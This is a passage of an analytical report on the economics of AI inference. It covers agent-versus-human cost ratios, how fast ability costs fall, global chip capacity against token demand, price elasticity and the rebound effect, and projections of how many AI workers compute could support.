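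Another source of error is that METR's data give each run's total tokens without separating those the agent read from those it wrote, which have different prices. Woodruff assumed an even split. If the totals include stored text that agents reread at a discount, this assumption overstates the cost, but Woodruff checked the assumption against a few runs with known costs and found it reasonable. METR also ran different models with different supporting software, which makes their costs harder to compare. Neither problem seems large enough to raise the figure from 3% to 100%.

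The human cost in the ratio may matter more. The people METR paid to do the tasks had never seen the code. Wiblin suggests that an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, which would raise a 3% cost ratio to 30%. In January, METR (2026) published a warning from one of the time-horizon paper's main authors that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

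Retrying doesn't fix every failure. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks the model will complete has to pay for attempts at all of them, check the results and give the failures to a person. METR argues that comparisons should ideally include all costs, and notes that GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, has measures that count the cost of the model, expert review and human rework.

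Suppose a human would do each of three tasks for $100. Each AI attempt costs $3, and checking it takes a tenth of the time a human would need to do the task, so it costs $10. The employer gives up after four failed attempts.

| Task | Attempts | Inference | Checking | Human rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model always succeeds | 1 | $3 | $10 | $0 | $13 |
| Model sometimes succeeds | 2 | $6 | $20 | $0 | $26 |
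| Model never succeeds | 4 | $12 | $40 | $100 | $152 |
| All three | 7 | $21 | $70 | $100 | $191 |

The employer saves about a third of the $300 that humans would have charged. Inference is only 11% of the bill, so making tokens ten times cheaper would save another $19. In this example, the cost of a finished piece of work depends mostly on how often the model succeeds and how quickly someone can check the result.

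Software suits AI partly because automated tests can do much of the checking. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively puts the 50% horizon for easily checked software tasks, as of March 2026, at between a month and several years if the AI can spend about as much as a human would cost. According to Wiblin, the best models often complete METR tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer has tasks long enough to measure them properly. The longest horizons therefore come from the work that is easiest to check, with budgets around human cost rather than 3% of it.

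AI research also involves the cost of running experiments. In July 2026, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated, mainly from interviews with two leading contributors, that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. It then had agents try to improve on a record from March, and calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a human is better value than the agent.

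The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did best, but an improvement of only about 1.2% corresponds to a $3,000 horizon. Beyond that amount, the money was better spent on people. According to METR, this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running the same agent again doesn't double the gain.

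Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even free tokens would have cut the bill by less than a third. METR thinks its setup, which gave the agents constant access to four H100 servers, was wasteful, but doubts that a better one would have improved the agents' best results. The contest is also unusually hard, because people had already spent a long time looking for improvements. Still, an agent can cost 3% as much as an engineer on a well-defined coding task and be worse value than an engineer on an open-ended research problem.

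### How long a new ability stays expensive

New abilities may be expensive at first because of how developers train reasoning models. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every run. From the charts OpenAI published for o1, he estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also reports that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but treats the 10,000-fold figure as shaky. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and training methods have probably improved since.

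Epoch AI's main objection is that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, and so missed how fast their abilities became cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. An ability that costs $50,000 per use at first would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate and $2,000 at the slower one.

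Epoch AI thinks the decline could slow. A model below a certain size may not work as a capable agent, however well its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models also tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in actual use, so employers may wait longer for a cheap, reliable version than they would expect from the benchmark trend.

Greenblatt has worked through what a period of high costs would mean for the number of AI workers. In his scenario, the first AIs to match top human experts cost ten times as much as the experts do. If OpenAI's spending on compute triples every year for three years, from about $5 billion a year, it reaches some $15 million an hour. Greenblatt assumes that an expert costs $300 an hour and that AI runs about four hours for every hour a human works:

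$15 million ÷ ($300 × 10) × 4 = 20,000 expert-equivalents

Earlier estimates for this stage were in the tens or hundreds of millions. Greenblatt considers it plausible that the shortage would last three months or less, with AI speeding up research. For that to happen, costs would have to fall much faster than Epoch AI's rate. The AI experts would match human cost after a tenfold fall, which takes a year if costs fall 10-fold a year and about 17 months if they fall 5-fold. If spending on compute also keeps tripling every year, the 20,000 AI experts would become 300,000 to 600,000 after a year.

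## Does cheaper inference ease the shortage of chips, or add to demand?

AI workers share chips with chatbots, search engines and every other use of AI. Cheaper inference eases the shortage if it lets the same chips do more of this work, but makes it worse if it attracts enough new use.

### What the world's chips can produce

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that is about as capable as GPT-5. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumed 1,000 tokens of output per request and varied only the length of the input.

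| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Equivalent AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 640 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 190 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 16 million |

The last column, which is not from Epoch AI, is a day's output divided by 2.7 million tokens per working day, the ratio behind the earlier estimate of 7 million AI workers for OpenAI. It is very rough, but it shows how much input length matters. An average agentic coding request has around 25,000 input tokens, and long coding sessions reach several hundred thousand.

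A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input in parallel and stores the results for each token. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the stored results for all the text so far.

Longer inputs slow down both stages. In the first, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones (attention), so an input 16 times as long needs about 256 times as much computation for this step. In the second, the chips fetch the parameters once for all the users in a batch, but must fetch each user's stored text separately. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the stored text of an 8,000-token request takes up less than 0.3 gigabytes. At 128,000 tokens, the stored text exceeds 4 gigabytes, so with about 120 users the chips spend as long fetching stored text as fetching the parameters.

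Much of the 40-fold fall in output comes simply from the longer inputs. With 128,000-token inputs, the chips process 16 times as much text for the same 1,000 tokens of output. That alone could cut output by up to 16-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 2.5 to be explained by the extra attention and memory traffic.

Epoch AI assumed that every request was new, so the chips had to process all 128,000 tokens from scratch. Real agents add a little text at each step and reuse the rest. In *AgentX*, a test of how well chips serve coding agents, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that over 95% of the context is already in storage. That leaves the chips only about 6,400 of the 128,000 tokens to process, though they still have to hold and fetch the stored text. The 500 million figure is therefore probably too low for agents using this model. The 20 billion figure is less relevant, since Quilici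 and colleagues also report that long agentic jobs now dominate inference traffic. However, Epoch AI guesses that the best closed models are larger than Kimi K2.6, and larger models would produce fewer tokens.

### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Epoch AI estimated that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and input length. Newer figures are mixed. Li (2026) proposed an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as computing speed, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Using that index, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for computing power alone. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates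 that the total stock of computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but this growth will slow towards 2.5-fold if the trend in sales continues.

Demand is harder to measure. In its May estimate, Epoch AI used total traffic as one proxy. Google said it processed 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had grown around tenfold in a year.

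These totals probably include text that models read as well as text they write. With eight tokens read for each one written, 5 billion tokens per second includes about 560 million tokens of output, a small fraction of the 20 billion that Blackwell chips could produce. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in a little over three years.

The other proxy, usage by the heaviest users, suggests the shortage is closer. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily, roughly 14 million people, used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The top of that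 range is eight times what the chips could supply with 128,000-token inputs. But the Apple figure is a spending limit, not actual use, and few of the world's engineers work for employers that can afford $300 a day per engineer.

Epoch AI says these proxies are all imperfect. Nobody outside the companies knows the mix of large and small models behind the tokens, how much longer inputs have become, or how much price changes affected use. The mix of models matters most because the 3.4-fold growth in supply is for a fixed model, while the tenfold growth in demand counts tokens from any model. If the average token took a third as much computation each year as the year before, in line with the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, supply would grow 10.2-fold a year, enough to close the gap. Epoch AI still thinks demand is probably outpacing supply, especially for long agentic work.

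In October, Epoch AI published *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an estimate based on projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. Running today's best models day and night, that hardware could supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, it could match 8 billion employees. These figures count running time, not how much useful work an agent does in an hour.

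If only a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But continued fivefold growth would take the leading developers' revenue to only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Li and Bye warn of a possible glut. To sell that fifth for $1 trillion, providers would have to cut prices to between a fifth and two-fifths of their current level, which would not be unusual given how fast prices have fallen. The glut would hurt investors, but employers would get more AI workers at lower prices.

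### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If they use so much more that total consumption of the underlying resource rises, the result is the Jevons paradox. Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the price falls to a fraction p of its old level, then

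use changes by a factor of p^(−ε), and spending by a factor of p^(1−ε)

At an elasticity of 1, a 10% price cut raises use by about 11% and leaves spending unchanged. Above 1, spending rises. Suppose that better algorithms cut both the price of a token and the chip time it takes by a factor of ten:

| Elasticity | Use of tokens | Spending, and chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
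| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

If the price falls because providers accept lower margins, the number of chips needed rises in step with use, whatever the elasticity.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many providers sell the same open-weight models. They looked at how each provider's sales of a given model changed with its price, rather than comparing different models, because better models cost more and also attract more use. They found an elasticity of 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could easily be below 1.

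The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller, because a provider that cuts its price alone takes customers from others selling the identical model, which can't happen if they all cut prices together. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, though they leave open a larger response over several years. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a newsletter post by whoisnnamdi, puts the elasticity at almost exactly one, but it also uses OpenRouter data, so it isn't an independent check.

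A set of discounts in summer 2026 produced a larger response. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, which uses the marketplace's own figures, reports that a price cut of about 90% for GPT-5.6 Luna raised its daily use 13.8-fold, and a cut of about 60% for Terra raised its use 5.6-fold. Those changes imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. Use of Sol, which launched the same day without a discount, grew by only 11%.

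But about three quarters of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from other companies' models. Some buyers may also have moved to OpenRouter from OpenAI's own service, since OpenRouter had temporarily halved the price. In the six days after that discount ended, average use of the two models was 38% higher than during it, so use was evidently growing for reasons other than price.

The same is true of the market as a whole. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant during 2025, even as the price of any given level of performance fell steeply. Buyers put the savings into better models. Lower prices per token therefore can't explain the growth in tokens, which more likely came from AI becoming useful for more work. Such growth can exhaust the supply of chips even if the elasticity is well below 1.

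### Spending and rationing in 2026

OpenAI's own staff are an extreme case. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, which are higher than OpenAI's actual costs. METR's $120-an-hour engineer would earn $960 in an eight-hour day. If AI did the same work for 3% of that pay, $2,400 would buy over 80 days of engineering work every day, so much of the spending presumably goes on failed attempts, repeated runs and work for which nobody would have hired a person. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the recent growth in this spending. A full year of monthly doubling would mean a 4,000-fold increase, which no growth in chips could support.

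Other companies have to pay their AI bills in full. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that rising bills were pushing companies to limit use and look for cheaper models. These companies have reached the limit of what they can afford, even though each task may cost far less than a person would charge.

The quantity of computing available also appears to be limited. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at busy hours and encouraged them to work at quieter times. Epoch AI says in its November overview of AI chips, listed in *Our latest work*, that demand still exceeds supply. It also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year.

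Prices at the top of the market have risen. Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Willison reports that Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December. A shortage of chips would raise prices, but so would better models that customers are willing to pay more for.

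Chip rents are a more direct sign of scarcity, and they suggest it is still moderate. In 2026 an H100 rented for a fifteenth of what Dwarkesh Patel thinks a chip that could replace an engineer would rent for.

### Small models for routine work

A chip shortage won't necessarily stop ordinary users from getting the AI services they have now. Epoch AI expects routine work to move to small, efficient models, while the largest models are kept for uses that justify a high price, such as coding. Much of the market already works this way. In December 2025, the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on an index of ability, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Programmers used models that scored 0.51 on average, and translators used models that averaged 0.32.

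Li and Bye's figures show how much it could help to give most of the work to a cheap model. Suppose the hardware could match the hours of 400 million full-time workers if it ran only the best models, which is within their range, or 8 billion if it ran only the cheap one. If the cheap model did 90% of the hours, the hardware could match about 2.8 billion workers, 280 million of them with the best models. The best models would do 10% of the hours but take up about 70% of the hardware.

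The division between routine and advanced work also shifts. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, so ordinary users were also moving to higher-scoring models. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, adds that cheaper models can attract enough new use to raise total demand.

Scarce capacity also goes to whoever pays most, who isn't always the person who would do the most good with it. On OpenRouter, people working on search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens read, while people doing legal work paid $0.16. Quotas don't direct capacity to the most valuable uses either, since they depend on when someone asks.

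### From 7 million AI workers to 3.5 billion

How fast the number of AI workers can grow depends heavily on whether their work keeps using more tokens. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose OpenAI starts with the 7 million AI workers that Epoch AI estimated it could run in October 2025. If inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, the number of workers grows 10.2-fold a year. If an hour of work also takes three times as many tokens each year, the efficiency gain is cancelled and the number of workers grows only 3.4-fold.

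| Years from start | Same tokens per hour of work | Tokens per hour triple yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 million | 7 million |
| 1 | 71 million | 24 million |
| 2 | 730 million | 81 million |
| 3 | 7.4 billion | 280 million |
| 4 | – | 940 million |
| 5 | – | 3.2 billion |

The number of AI workers reaches 3.5 billion, roughly the size of the world's workforce, after 2.7 years in the faster case and 5.1 years in the slower one. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Li's figures for agentic work, the times fall to 2.4 and 4.1 years.

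The starting number of workers is as uncertain as the growth rates. Epoch AI's interval runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers. At the original growth rates, starting from 400,000 would give 3.9 years in the faster case and 7.4 in the slower one, while starting from 300 million would give 1.1 and 2.0 years.

Both cases assume that OpenAI's capacity grows as fast as the world's, that all of it runs AI workers rather than chatbots or training, and that factories and power supplies keep up. They also assume that the gains from chips and algorithms are separate, although some algorithms save money only on chips built for them.

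The faster case fits routine work such as claims processing, and the slower one is closer to the situation of employers who always want the newest abilities.

### Compute as the scarce input

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute. The model takes the growth of compute as given and assumes that it never ends. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without ever more of it. Other work, such as arts and crafts, is not. As compute grows, AI comes to do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is then

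Y = A × (Q + Σ αₛHₛ)

Here Q is total compute, Hₛ is the number of people with skill s, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Replacing one person with skill s in the work that would take the most compute requires αₛ units of compute. The contributions of people and compute to output are added together, so once Q is large, output grows as fast as Q.

That stage may be years away. Restrepo estimates the world's computing power at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all of today's chips would match at most 100,000 people. If Q grew 3.4-fold a year, matching 8 billion people would take 9 to 13 years. Counting tokens instead of brain operations would make that estimate much shorter.

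Cheaper inference means a lower α. If α halved for every kind of work, the same chips would do twice as much and A would double. In a competitive market the price of compute equals A, so the rent for a chip would double too. A person's wage, A × αₛ, would stay the same. Restrepo assumes that α eventually stops falling, after which output can grow only as fast as the supply of compute.
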